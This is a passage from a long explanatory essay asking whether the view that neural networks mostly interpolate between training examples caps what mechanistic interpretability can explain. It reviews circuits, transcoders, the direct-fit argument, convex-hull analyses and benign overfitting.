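# If neural networks mostly interpolate, how far can mechanistic interpretability go?

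## Neural networks, training data and mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behavior by the computations its parts carry out. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets using examples. Engineers choose the shape of the function and the examples but not the weights, so nobody knows in advance what method the trained network will use to get from a question to an answer. Researchers in this field examine the network's internal computations to find out. How much they can hope to find depends on what sort of method training tends to produce, and people disagree about that. Some think networks learn general rules, while others think they mostly fill in the space between examples they have already fitted.

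### Training and testing

A network is a stack of layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, adds a list of constants *b*, and applies a nonlinear function to each result. The usual choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the layer computes ReLU(*Wx* + *b*). Each output is the activation of one neuron. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of these layers could be replaced by a single layer.

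Training starts from random weights, the model's adjustable numbers. For a language model, each example is a snippet of text, and the right answer is the word that comes next. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, this happens trillions of times, in models with billions or trillions of weights. Anyone with access to the finished model can read every weight and record every activation on any prompt, but these numbers alone don't explain the model's behavior.

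A good score on the training examples is weak evidence that a network can do a task, because the network could have stored the answers. Researchers therefore test it on examples held back from training. Generalization is correct behavior on inputs that were not in the training data. Memorization is storing information about particular training examples that does not help with other examples. A test score separates the two reasonably well, but it doesn't show how the network gets its answers. Two networks can do equally well on the held-back examples and then behave differently on an unusual input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as a main reason for studying the inside of a network.

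### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. The model turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of some thousands of numbers, and sends it up through the layers. The running vector at one token's position is that position's residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it:

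*h*(new) = *h*(old) + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector equals the original token vector plus a contribution from every component. Researchers can study these contributions one at a time, which is a large part of why transformers suit mechanistic interpretability.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head assigns shares that sum to one to that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a mixture of their information in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies the bent function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each of its neurons has an input pattern, which determines when the neuron is active, and an output vector, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. A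 final step converts the top vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To produce more text, the model appends the chosen token and runs again.

### What researchers look for

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. They divide the work into breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. They say the work is driven by the hypothesis that generalization arises from shared computation. If this is true, finding one mechanism can explain the network's behavior on all the inputs that use it.

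In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares understanding a neural network to reverse-engineering a computer program from its raw binary. The space of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody could understand the network by going through inputs one by one. Programs have the same problem, but a programmer can read the code, which describes what a program does without listing cases. Olah hopes that a network's weights can serve as code in the same way, which assumes that weights are like code in this respect. Olah also warns against expecting a short explanation, because the work should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

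Olah compares a neural network's *features* to the variables in a program. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. In many sets of word vectors, for example, gender is roughly a direction, so the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the associated behavior.

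Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one feature. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced it in a tiny network trained to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them, using the formula *x′* = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*). When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it represented extra ones in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, but rare features seldom occur together, and the ReLU can remove small amounts of noise. It is less certain that superposition also explains why neurons in large language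 models respond to unrelated things. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis there and cite work in which neurons responded to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. For example, two attention heads in sequence in a small transformer can continue the pattern A B C A B with C. The first head marks each token with the one before it, and the second uses these marks to find the token that followed B last time.

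To find out which parts of a network belong to a circuit, researchers interfere with them. *Ablation* means switching off a part, often by fixing it at its average value, to see what depends on it. If a model can no longer complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" once an attention head is off, the head mattered somehow. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it could have mattered for several reasons, since the activations also carry the information that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a place. *Activation patching*, which is more selective, measures a part's causal effect by replacing its activation with its value on another input. Lincroft and colleagues copy one activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris. Patching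 from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead pick out the parts that deal with language.

These tests can miss parts of a network that matter. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one shows whether that activation is enough to restore the behavior. Copying in the other direction shows whether the behavior needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two parts can produce the behavior alone, disabling one changes nothing, so a researcher who runs only the second test will miss both. Real models contain such backups, though usually imperfect ones. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

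*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation or circuit matches what the full network does. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, measured it on prompts such as "226 – 68 =". They fixed every part outside the circuit at its average and recorded the score of the correct answer relative to the model's top-scoring answer. They then placed the result on a scale:

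*F* = (score with circuit only − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

By this measure, a subtraction circuit with *F* = 0.9 keeps nine tenths of the model's performance when the activations outside the circuit are replaced with their averages. The whole network scores 1 by definition, so a faithfulness score means little unless the circuit's size is also reported. The score also doesn't show what the parts inside the circuit do.

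### Replacement models

Because of superposition, the neurons that researchers can see may not be the network's meaningful units. Researchers often respond by training a *replacement model*, a more readable network that imitates part of the original, and deriving explanations from it.

The *sparse autoencoder* imitates a set of activations. It takes an activation vector *h* from one place in the model, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations *z*, and rebuilds *h* from that list. Training minimizes

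‖*h* − rebuilt *h*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes having many active features, so that only a few are active on any one token. Researchers then collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the network in terms of features, but it doesn't show how an MLP turned its input into its output. A *transcoder* has the same form and the same penalty, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain the advantage with a feature for Polish surnames. With autoencoders, a researcher can show that this feature activated a later feature in one particular sentence without knowing whether it does so in general. With transcoders,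 the direct influence of one feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation on that input multiplied by a connection strength that depends only on the transcoders' weights. The connection strength is therefore the same for every input, which allows the kind of general statement Olah's analogy calls for.

The transcoder also seems to recover real structure better, at least where someone can check. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model whose true MLP components are known by construction, and reports that the transcoder's vectors were on average 52.6 percent closer to the true ones, by cosine similarity, than the autoencoder's.

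For ordinary language models, there is no known correct mechanism to check an interpretation against, and the substitutes are imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a transcoder whose features can write to every later layer. Their largest version gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, which excluded very easy cases. For any single prompt, they can add corrections that make the outputs match exactly. Even then, they note, the replacement may reach the output by a different mechanism, so they test its predictions by intervening on the original model.

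It is also less clear now that neurons need replacing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that in the later layers a large share of the feature activity, often around half, came from features that nearly duplicate a single neuron. These were also the features that reappeared when they retrained from a different random start. Keeping only the most active neurons, plus a small trained correction, reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but transcoders were much better at isolating very specific things, such as particular two-word phrases. So some of the units researchers find with transcoders are really in the network, while a fair number of the rest may be artifacts of how transcoders imitate it.

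### A procedure, many cues or stored cases

If these tools worked perfectly, a researcher studying a network that answers "226 – 68 =" correctly might find that it runs a short procedure, has stored the case, or combines many heuristics. A heuristic here is a simple cue that favors the right answer over a limited range of inputs without carrying out the full rule. Nikankin and colleagues set up their study of arithmetic around the choice between a procedure and memorization, but ended up arguing for heuristics.

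Counting is the easiest way to see the difference in what a person could understand. In Llama3-8B, one of the models they studied, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, and 501,501 subtractions have both inputs and the answer in that range.

Children learn at school to subtract by working from the right, one digit at a time, and borrowing from the next column when the upper digit is too small. This short procedure works for numbers of any length. Someone who found it in the network's weights could predict the network's answer to a problem nobody had tried. If the network got one step wrong, such as borrowing across a zero, they could also predict the wrong answers that would result.

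Now suppose the network uses cues. One neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180 when the true result falls in that range. A second raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers between 140 and 165. Only 158 gets all three boosts, so the network outputs 158. Each cue is easy to understand, but understanding one tells us little about any particular answer, because the answer depends on the balance among all the active cues. A full explanation has to list every cue and its strength. That list could be far shorter than half a million entries and still be too long for anyone to hold in mind. A person might learn which kinds of problem the cues cover badly without being able to work out a given answer by hand.

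If the network stores cases, an explanation of it is about as long as the table of those cases. A person could understand the retrieval rule from one sentence, perhaps "find the most similar stored problems and blend their answers", but could not use it to predict an answer without the stored cases. Such a network has no *compact explanation*, meaning an account much shorter than a list of its weights or of its input-output pairs.

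Actual networks may not fit neatly into one of these categories. Column subtraction itself relies on a small memorized table of digit differences, and a cue that covers a narrow enough range is hard to tell from a stored case. The important difference for interpretability is how much longer the explanation gets as the network handles more inputs. It hardly grows for a procedure, grows roughly in step with the data for stored cases, and falls somewhere between for cues. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein's direct-fit view is that networks succeed by fitting dense data without modeling the rules behind it, which would put them toward the stored-case end. If that is right, there may be no short program in the weights to recover for much of what a network does.

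## The direct-fit argument, premise by premise

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) wrote mainly about the brain. They complained that neuroscientists vary one or two factors at a time in the laboratory and then report tidy coding principles, which may reflect the design of the experiments more than how the brain works. They cited artificial networks as proof that a system can cope with the real world without such principles. They did not set out to refute mechanistic interpretability, so anyone who uses their view against it has to add steps that are weaker than those in the original argument.

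### Direct fit and the interpolation zone

A model with too many parameters (adjustable numbers), fitted to a few noisy points from a parabola, may pass through every point but swing wildly in between. Hasson and colleagues call this *explosive overfit*. The textbook remedy is an *ideal fit*, a model with few parameters that recovers the rule behind the data, in this case *y* = θ₀ + θ₁*x* + θ₂*x*². An ideal fit can predict points far from the ones it was fitted to, if the rule still holds there.

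*Direct fit* also uses far more parameters than the rule would need and matches the training data closely, but it passes smoothly between the points. Regularization, meaning any pressure during training toward smoother or sparser solutions, keeps the model from swinging between them. This pressure can be completely generic, so nobody has to know the rule to apply it. The fitted model then predicts well in the *interpolation zone*, the region of possible inputs that the training data cover densely, and badly outside it. The paper describes prediction inside the zone as a local process that places a new observation among past ones using "simple, local heuristics, like nearest neighbors or averaging".

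The need to extrapolate depends on the amount of data. A psychologist with a narrow set of measurements has to hope for a rule that holds beyond them, because most of the world lies outside them. With hundreds of millions of varied training examples, most of the inputs a model ever receives may lie inside the interpolation zone, in which case its inability to extrapolate hardly matters.

The authors give five requirements for this to work:

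- The world must have structure.
- The training data must sample it densely and widely.
- The model needs a high-dimensional space in which to encode what it learns.
- The training objective must reward useful distinctions.
- Regularization must be strong enough to prevent explosive overfit.

The need for structure explains why the same network can memorize randomly shuffled image labels without generalizing at all, yet generalize well when the labels are correct. The need for wide sampling explains why a face recognizer trained only on front views would do badly on profiles.

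Hasson and colleagues use face recognition as their main worked example. FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters, converts the 145,200 numbers in a cropped photograph into a point in a 128-dimensional space. Training moves photographs of the same person closer together in that space and photographs of different people farther apart. FaceNet's developers trained it on 200 million images of 8 million people, and it also worked on a million images of people who were not in the training set. Hasson and colleagues count this as interpolation because the training set spanned nearly all the ways in which faces vary. Without having tested either case, they expect the same network to do poorly on East Asian faces if it is trained only on Western ones, and to perform much like a human if it is trained on about 5,000 people.

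### The sine experiments

The experiments they did run are much smaller. They trained a network to predict *y* from *x* on 10,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with *x* between −5 and 5. The network had one input, three hidden layers of 300 units and one output. That gives it 300 + 300² + 300² + 300 = 180,600 weights, while a formula with one free parameter describes the same curve. They then tested the network on 10,000 new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions were as accurate as the formula's between −5 and 5, but did not follow the curve at all outside that range.

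A second network, an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step, showed the same pattern on time series. It received 100 values covering one second of a sine wave and had to predict the next 100. The training waves had frequencies from 2.5 to 4.5 Hz, excluding exactly 3 and 4 Hz. The network predicted the 3 and 4 Hz waves correctly but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6 Hz.

The second experiment used the same network on different data. The data now followed the sine curve only between −5 and 5. From there out to −15 and 15, they followed a random walk, a curve made by adding up random steps. After training on 30,000 points from the whole range, the network accurately predicted 30,000 new ones. Extending the sine rule from the middle section would have given wrong predictions almost everywhere else. Extrapolating a rule is only useful if the rule holds elsewhere, and the paper argues that in complicated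 domains it often won't.

The first experiment is weaker evidence about mechanism than it looks. The training points lie about a thousandth of a unit apart on average, so averaging the nearest few would predict new points nearly as well, but the experiment tested only the network's outputs, not whether it computed them in a similar way. The failure outside the training range is also partly due to the network's design. With ReLU units, the output of a one-input network becomes a straight line once *x* is far enough from zero. With S-shaped functions, the other common choice, it levels off. Neither kind of network can follow a sine wave forever, whatever its weights, so it would fail somewhere even if it had a neat method for computing sines near zero.

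The random-walk result is more useful to a critic of interpretability. That network almost certainly has no compact explanation, because the walk it reproduces has no short description, and any account that accurately predicted the network's outputs would have to contain about as much information as the walk. So a network can generalize to new points even when there is no compact explanation to find in its weights. Interpolation apparently requires only that nearby inputs have similar outputs.

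### Glass boxes and byproducts

Hasson and colleagues call large neural networks "glass boxes" because engineers choose the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, and can read every weight. Critics call the same networks black boxes because the networks produce answers without explanations. Hasson and colleagues think people call networks opaque only because they assume that a network must have learned human-readable rules and then cannot find any. They would drop that assumption and understand networks through the three design choices.

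Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make a similar observation, adding the training data as a fourth open ingredient and saying that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. But they want a mathematical theory of training, which they compare to physics, to support mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. They don't conclude that the search for mechanisms is a mistake. This seems the better conclusion. The design choices help explain why networks of a certain kind work at all, but they reveal little about what one trained network will do with one unusual input. To find that out, someone would still have to run the network or look inside it.

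Researchers do sometimes find readable structure inside networks. "Direct Fit to Nature" argues that if a network trained on sine data contains something resembling a sine, this is because the experimenters put a sine into the data. The paper calls such rules an "emergent byproduct" of fitting and adds that the network does not "use" them to extrapolate. This conflates where the structure came from with whether the network uses it. The structure may well be an unintended product of training, and it may not help outside the interpolation zone. But neither point shows that the network doesn't use it inside the zone, where it could be what produces the answers.

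We can test whether it is idle. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three criteria from Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, ablating that information must make the model worse at its task, and patching it in when the input lacks the property must make the model more likely to mistake the input for one that has it. An idle byproduct could meet the first criterion but would fail the other two.

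### What the authors concede

Near the end of the article, the authors limit their claim, offering direct fit mainly as an account of what psychologists call System 1, which is fast and automatic, rather than System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Human thought at its best, they say, finds underlying rules and applies them to new kinds of situations. They list inventing stories and developing mathematics and logic among the capacities that seem out of reach for direct-fit models, and they concede that networks "fail miserably" when they have to generalize across contexts. They also admit that they don't know how far System 2 goes beyond System 1, since networks were already taking on tasks such as translation and calculus that people had once reserved for System 2.

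That line has moved a long way since 2020. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list advanced mathematical problems among the tasks that networks can do but no human knows how to program. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026), which Hasson also co-wrote, says that large language models have mastered human language as no earlier computational system had. Either interpolation can do much more than the 2020 article suggested, or networks trained this way learn to do something besides interpolate.

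The authors also make a concession that matters more for interpretability, because they hold that System 2 can arise only from direct-fit machinery. They want psychologists to ask how people "extract explicit and compact knowledge about the outside world" from billions of directly fitted weights. So on their view, a brain that learned by blind fitting can come to subtract column by column. If so, blind fitting does not rule out a mechanism that follows a rule.

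### The argument and who makes it

Turned against mechanistic interpretability, the direct-fit view becomes an argument in four steps:

1. Neural networks generalize by interpolating between training examples.
2. Interpolating needs no general rule.
3. Where a network uses no general rule, its weights hold no compact explanation of its behavior.
4. So there is a ceiling on how far human-comprehensible accounts of networks can go.

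Hasson and colleagues assert steps 1 and 2 for both brains and artificial networks. They don't state step 3. The closest they come is saying that a simple design "does not guarantee the interpretability we initially sought", which leaves open that people might find some. They state a hedged version of step 4, that contrived experiments meant to recover simple, readable representations from direct-fit networks may never give the kind of understanding people want. But this worry is chiefly about laboratory methods in neuroscience, and researchers who study artificial networks can use natural inputs.

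Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, come closer to step 3. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They conjecture that brains are similar, with rules for learning and development that are far easier to understand than what results from them. In their example, tic-tac-toe can be summed up in three rules, but nobody has a compact description of how to play Go well, though they grant that someone may yet find one. Others make the argument about AI directly. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that much of a model's complexity is there to handle cases that no simple rule gets right.

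### What would count against the premises

The claim that networks generalize by interpolating is hard to test as it stands, because whenever a network succeeds on a new input, a defender can say that the input was in the interpolation zone. "Direct Fit to Nature" does this with FaceNet's success on faces it wasn't trained on. The claim can be tested only if someone draws the boundary of the zone from the training data before seeing the results. Success well outside that boundary would then count against it. People also mean different things by interpolation, and the boundary depends on which definition is used.

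The random walk shows that interpolation along a line needs no general rule. In many dimensions, it is less clear what the premise means. A grid with only two positions along each of FaceNet's 128 dimensions has 2¹²⁸ points, or about 3 × 10³⁸, but the training set had only 200 million images, so "dense" must mean something different for faces than it did for the sine curve. The likely reply is that real faces fill only a small, smooth part of the space of possible images, but "Direct Fit to Nature" puts even that part at over 100 dimensions. The network also has to convert pixels into a space where two photographs of the same person lie close together. Averaging neighbors doesn't explain how it does this, and a general rule could be involved.

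Evidence against the premise would come from tasks where very similar inputs often have different answers. One such task is judging whether the digits in a list add up to an even number, since changing any digit by one reverses the answer. A network that did this correctly on lists unlike any in its training data would have to do more than average over similar inputs.

The argument also moves from what interpolation needs (step 2) to what a network uses (step 3). A network that could manage without a rule might still learn one if the rule were the easiest way to fit the data. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether deep learning favors simple functions in some precise sense, and whether sparse features and circuits would follow from such a preference. If both answers are yes, the argument fails at step 3 even if the earlier steps are true.

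Step 3 confuses the rule behind the data with the method inside the network. Take the curve *y* = sin *x* between −5 and 5. A polynomial with five terms, in *x*, *x*³, *x*⁵, *x*⁷ and *x*⁹, can stay within a thousandth of the curve over the whole range. At *x* = 15, one such polynomial gives about 32,000, where the sine is 0.65. A network that computed this polynomial over its training range would look like a perfect case of direct fit, accurate inside the zone and far off outside it. Five numbers would be enough to explain what it does, even though it would not contain the sine rule. So a network would refute step 3 even if it failed to extrapolate, as long as it had a short explanation that predicts its outputs inside the zone and still holds when researchers intervene on its parts.

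### Blind evolution and biological mechanisms

Hasson and colleagues don't expect readable mechanisms, mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection has no aims or understanding, yet a short theory of it accounts for a vast range of organisms. Nobody rejects the theory because it can't predict which species will exist in a million years. Hasson and colleagues want the same standard for learning. They think people should understand the fitting process and stop demanding elegant design in its products. They call it "only happy coincidence" when the products of evolution are interpretable.

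Biologists accept that selection is blind, and they still work out how the heart pumps blood and how the retina turns light into nerve signals. The direct-fit paper itself lists photosynthesis, gills, wings and retinas as biological mechanisms. The blindness of selection concerns how a mechanism arose and doesn't settle whether there is one to find. Simon and colleagues also compare training to evolution, but they do so because training helps explain a network's mechanisms, which assumes that there are mechanisms to explain.

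Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give a reason to think that readable structure is often more than a coincidence. Their contravariance principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer kinds of system can do it. Swimming fins evolved separately in several lineages, yet resemble one another in the ways that matter for swimming. Networks trained only to recognize objects, without any recordings from brains, also turned out to predict the responses of neurons in the primate visual system. A demanding enough task can evidently push a blind process toward a particular solution. Cao and Yamins add that some traits result from drift or historical accident, and that there is then no good answer to why the organism has them. We could still explain how those traits work, which is the kind of explanation that researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for in networks.

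They also agree with part of the direct-fit view. Any system that results from repeated optimization, they write, is likely to have a complex form, and there is no good reason to expect a short formula for it. Their example is V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Neuroscientists have long modeled its cells as edge detectors, with a pattern of sensitivity at position (*x*, *y*) given by

*g*(*x*, *y*) ∼ exp[−(*x*² + *y*²)/2] · exp[2π*if*(*x* cos θ + *y* sin θ)]

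where *f* is the frequency of the edge pattern that the cell prefers and θ is its orientation. A reader can see from the formula what each cell will respond to. It is a good approximation, but the early layers of deep networks trained on object recognition predict the cells' responses substantially better, and nobody has a one-line formula for those. If trained networks are like organisms, then, researchers should expect compact accounts that are roughly right, with a remainder that resists them. This is a long way from finding no mechanisms at all.

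### Strong and weak ceilings

The conclusion in step 4 could be a *strong ceiling*, meaning that no behavior of a network has a compact explanation, or a *weak ceiling*, meaning that much of its behavior has none. The premises contain no exceptions, so if they were all true, they would imply the strong ceiling. But one good counterexample would refute the strong ceiling, such as a circuit that lets researchers predict a model's behavior on new inputs. The authors' concession about deliberate reasoning fits only the weak ceiling, and so does the contrast between tic-tac-toe and Go.

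The weak ceiling is a claim about quantity, so single examples can't confirm or refute it. Researchers would have to estimate how much of a network's behavior short explanations cover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect that share to be large. They argue that structure in data is the same thing as compressibility, and that a network generalizes to the extent that it has learned the structure of the world from its training data. A network that generalizes would therefore contain an implicit explanation, which researchers can try to extract. They acknowledge that some models memorize answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

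Their argument starts from the assumption that the world is structured, which Hasson and colleagues also require. The random walk shows how the argument can fail, since a curve can have enough structure for interpolation and still be nearly impossible to compress. The disagreement is therefore as much about the world as about networks, because it depends on how much of a subject such as language is like the sine curve and how much is like the random walk.

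Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their own position Explanatory Optimism and also divide it in two. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important to the behavior of a suitable kind of intelligence, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. They offer no argument for either version and ask others to formalize and prove them. Weak optimism is compatible with a weak ceiling, since both would be correct if 60 percent of a model's behavior had a short explanation and 40 percent had none.

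Even strong optimism might hold under a weak ceiling, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, memory aids and other tools, and with enough help people might understand an explanation that isn't compact. Step 4 therefore depends on the assumption that people can't use long explanations. We would have evidence against that assumption if people used a long but searchable account to predict what a network does on inputs they hadn't tried, much as programmers find their way around code that none of them has read in full.

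Any estimate of a ceiling also has to specify an accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". The edge-detector formula is a compact explanation of V1 cells, but deep networks predict those cells better, and nobody has found a compact explanation at the networks' precision.

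## What interpolation means: convex hull, zero training error, local averaging

The direct-fit argument starts from the claim that neural networks generalize by interpolating between training examples. Researchers use "interpolation" in at least three ways, and the claim can be true in one sense and false in another. Suppose a network *f* has trained on inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with correct outputs *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, and now receives a new input *x*.

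In *convex-hull interpolation*, the new input is a weighted average of training inputs:

*x* = α₁*x*₁ + … + αₙ*x*ₙ, where every α is at least 0 and they sum to 1

All the points that meet this condition make up the convex hull of the training data. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

A *zero-training-error fit* matches every training example exactly, so that *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i*. Theorists also call this the interpolation regime.

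*Local averaging* means predicting from the outcomes of similar training examples:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁(*x*)*y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ(*x*)*y*ₙ

Here too the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1, and the largest go to the training inputs most similar to *x*.

Being in the convex hull is a property of the new input, regardless of the model. Zero training error is a property of the model's outputs on the training inputs. Local averaging is a way to predict a new output from nearby training outputs. None of the three implies either of the others, as one-dimensional examples show. If we fit a straight line to scattered points by least squares and evaluate it at their average *x*, the input is inside the hull. But the line misses most of the training points, and its prediction there is the average of all the training outputs, not just the nearby ones. A high-degree polynomial that passes through every point has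 zero training error. Far to the right of the points, though, the input is outside the hull, and the polynomial's prediction may be far above every training output, which no average could be. Averaging the outputs of the two nearest training points is still local averaging when the input is far outside the hull. This method doesn't fit the training data exactly either, because at each training point it mixes in a neighbor's output.

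### Test images and the convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull of the training data. They argued that this holds even for photographs, which vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. In one test, they generated points along a curve that bent through more and more dimensions, though a single number could still locate any point on it. The number of training points needed to keep a new point's chance of landing in the hull constant grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. When the data instead filled a flat four-dimensional space, placing that space inside a larger one did not change the number needed.

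So the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, not that of the data's own surface. A coiled spring, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but the smallest flat space containing it has three dimensions.

Interpolation could happen in the network's internal representation rather than among raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet18, an image classifier that represents each picture by 512 numbers. They picked some of the 512 dimensions at random and counted how many of 100,000 ImageNet test images fell inside the convex hull of a million training images in those dimensions.

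| Dimensions kept | Trained ResNet18 | Untrained ResNet18 | Random projection of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 81% |
| 20 | 26% | 30% | 48% |
| 30 | 1% | 3% | 22% |

Training the network did not bring the test images inside the convex hull of the training images. With all 512 dimensions, the share of test images inside the hull should be no higher than about 1 percent, because a point inside the full hull is also inside the hull for any 30 of its dimensions.

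The same paper misstates a theorem about random points in a *d*-dimensional ball. Balestriero and colleagues write that a new point almost surely lies in the hull of *N* others once *N* exceeds 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and they credit this to a 1988 paper by Bárány and Füredi. But Bárány (2001) gives the result for a different event, that no point in the set lies in the hull of the others. The probability of this tends to one when *N* is below 2^(*d*/2)/*d* and to zero when *N* is above *d*·2^(*d*/2). It takes far fewer points for some point to lie in the hull of the others than for one particular new point to do so. Similarly, among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but it takes 253 people to make a match with your own birthday probable.

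*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) gives the threshold for one new point. If *N* grows as (*d*/2*c*)^(*d*/2), the hull's share of the ball tends to e^(−*c*). For the hull to fill half of a 100-dimensional ball, *N* must be about 10⁹³, while the misquoted version puts it at about 10¹³. In 30 dimensions the misquoted version gives only about 1,100 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 1 percent in the table, although images are not spread evenly through a ball. The correction therefore strengthens the case for extrapolation.

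### Dense coverage outside the hull

In their direct-fit view, Hasson and colleagues define the interpolation zone by dense coverage, which is a different condition from lying inside the convex hull. Suppose the training points are 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Their hull is a polygon with those points as its corners, so any new point on the circle lies outside it. But the new point is within about 0.003 of a training point, so copying the value at the nearest training point would work very well for any smooth function. The center of the circle is inside the hull but at distance 1 from every training point.

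Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, lies outside the convex hull of the training images. This was true both in pixels and in the 64 numbers that a trained network computed just before classifying. In pixel space, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. By comparison, two training images are on average 4,838 units apart, and the two most distant are 13,621 apart. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation and distinguishes it from leaving the scope of the data, as a shoe classifier would if given scans of liver tumors.

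These distances give the direct-fit view some support, since the test images are near the training data, but they don't show dense coverage. For a test image that Yousefzadeh examined closely, the nearest single training image was much farther away than the hull, and it differed in ways that had little to do with the object in the picture. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity, because moving a cat from one side of a photograph to the other changes many pixels. The reply therefore works only if the network has learned a surface, or a representation, on which pictures of similar things are close together.

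### Fitting every training example

Statisticians long regarded a perfect fit to noisy data as a sign of overfitting. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that, in classical learning theory, training error is a reliable guide to error on new data only if the learner chooses from a limited class of functions. If the class can fit any labels, the theory gives no guarantee about error on new data.

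In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can reach zero training error even on random labels, which leave nothing to generalize from. A network with zero training error may therefore generalize well or not at all.

Belkin and colleagues described *double descent* in 2019. As a model gets larger, its error on new data falls, then climbs to a peak at about the size where the model can only just fit all the training data, and then falls again. Roughly speaking, a model at the peak has only one way to fit every point, even if the resulting curve is erratic, while a larger model has many ways, and training can settle on a smoother one. Theorists call it *benign overfitting* when a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well.

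These results looked like peculiarities of neural networks, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced them with much simpler models. One was a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that grew with the power of *x*:

loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ*w*ⱼ², with γ > 1

The model uses low powers where they suffice and high ones only where the data demand them. It gave a reasonable curve for structured data and could also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson argues that an old kind of theorem covers all of this. For error rates, one version is

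error on new data ≤ training error + √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

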